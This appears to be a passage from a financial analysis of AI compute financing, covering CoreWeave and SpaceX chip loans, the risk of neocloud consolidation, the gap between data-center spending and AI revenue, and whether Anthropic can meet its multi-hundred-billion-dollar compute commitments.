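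The planned loan is also the best evidence against Musk. CoreWeave would borrow against its customers' contracts and expected the loan to get an investment-grade rating. If it closes at 7% to 7.5%, a neocloud without SpaceX's satellite and rocket businesses will have borrowed at a lower rate than SpaceX did for its chips. This is probably because CoreWeave's customers mostly can't cancel, so lenders can rely on their payments, whereas SpaceX's customers can leave and its lenders have to rely on SpaceX itself. But the two deals differ in other ways, and the rate came from early talks. CoreWeave's convertible notes and $2.6 billion loan are weaker evidence because it raised that money before the end of September, and Musk was describing the weeks afterward.

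His prediction is more believable for small neoclouds. CoreWeave has $132.5 billion in backlog to borrow against, but a company with a few thousand GPUs and short contracts has little to offer a lender except the chips. Even a good contract protects the lender only until it ends. KBRA's *AI Compute Financings* (2026) argues that the main question is whether customers will still want the chips at an attractive price by then, rather than whether the chips will still work.

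The demand for loans is also much larger than any deal so far. Scott Goodwin, a co-founder of the hedge fund manager Diameter Capital Partners, estimated in November that companies will need about $1.5 trillion to buy AI chips. SpaceX's $44 billion is about 3% of that. If lenders have to choose, they will probably favor borrowers with firm contracts or other income, and many small neoclouds have neither. Gartner's forecast that more than 80% of neoclouds will lose their independence by 2030 is consistent with this, but a company can also lose its independence by being bought at a good price.

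### Who has to pay in the end?

Lenders can fund AI computing for now, but they expect to be repaid. Craig Moffett says businesses outside the technology sector will ultimately pay for it, EconoTimes reported.

Anthropic's fees help SpaceX repay its lenders, but some of Anthropic's customers are software companies funded partly by investors. Payments between such companies can grow for years without bringing in revenue from outside the group. Eventually, enough organizations such as banks, hospitals and manufacturers have to pay for AI out of their ordinary income to cover the cost of the chips.

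Anthropic's full fee under its contract with SpaceX is about $37 billion a year. If companies paid Anthropic $100 a month for each employee who used Claude, Anthropic would need about 31 million of these users to cover that fee alone, before paying its other suppliers or its staff.

By Gartner's estimate, the whole industry has the same problem, because data center owners need $8.5 trillion through 2030 and can expect at most $3.6 trillion in AI-linked revenue. As a rough comparison, customers spent $168 billion in the cloud market in the third quarter of 2026, according to Synergy, or $672 billion at an annual rate. If spending for all of 2026 is $672 billion, it would have to grow by about 48% a year from 2027 to 2030 to total $8.5 trillion over the five years. If growth slowed to 25%, the total would be about $5.5 trillion.

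The market grew by 55% over the past year, so the required pace is possible, but it would have to last four more years. The market figure also counts some money twice and includes much ordinary cloud business. AI spending alone would therefore have to grow even faster, and Gartner in effect predicts that it won't.

Sellers such as Amazon and CoreWeave reply that they can't meet the demand they already have, and Andy Jassy expects AWS to become a business with more than $1 trillion in revenue within five to ten years. Microsoft's accounts lend this some support, since the leading AI developers supply only about a tenth of its cloud revenue. But much of the rest comes from office software and other services unrelated to AI.

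Full data centers are good evidence that buyers exist at today's prices, but weaker evidence that they will in 2029, because the customers could be developers spending investors' money as easily as banks spending their own. The shortage and Gartner's gap can both be real, because sellers are reporting on finished capacity, while Gartner's estimate includes capacity they have yet to build.

### Can Anthropic pay?

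For SpaceX, the question is mainly whether Anthropic can go on paying. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, when it spent $5.0 billion on short-term computing alone. Its revenue must therefore have been at least about $4.4 billion, and was surely much higher, since it also paid for long-term computing and staff. It came close to covering its costs while buying some of the most expensive computing on the market.

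If Anthropic is Customer B, its payments to SpaceX will soon rise from $5.0 billion in the third quarter to the full fee of $9.3 billion a quarter. If its revenue and other costs stayed the same, its operating loss would grow to about $4.8 billion a quarter. The roughly $131 billion it has on hand would cover losses of that size for almost seven years.

That is too optimistic, because Anthropic's other suppliers are also adding capacity. In the twelve months to September 2027, Anthropic expects to pay about $50 billion under its long-term commitments, including $4.3 billion that is conditional. It would pay SpaceX $34 billion to $37 billion over the same months. If the $50 billion doesn't already include the SpaceX payments, the total is $84 billion to $87 billion. Anthropic's present cash would cover payments at that rate for about a year and a half, even with no paying customers. There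 is little doubt that it can pay SpaceX through the spring of 2027, when it can first leave the agreement.

Anthropic's ability to pay for the later years of its computing commitments depends on its sales. It has committed at least $390 billion to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, three times its cash. Unless it cancels some of the capacity, about $259 billion would have to come from customers or new investors. Most of its revenue comes from businesses that pay according to use, so if they spent less, its revenue would fall within weeks, long before its largest bills did.

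Other sellers would suffer too. Anthropic also has agreements with the neoclouds Nscale and Lambda, as 杨 reported. If Anthropic's growth stalled, lenders to several of these companies would have reason to ask for higher interest rates at the same time. SpaceX would have to keep paying rent on its new chips while its largest customer was free to leave.
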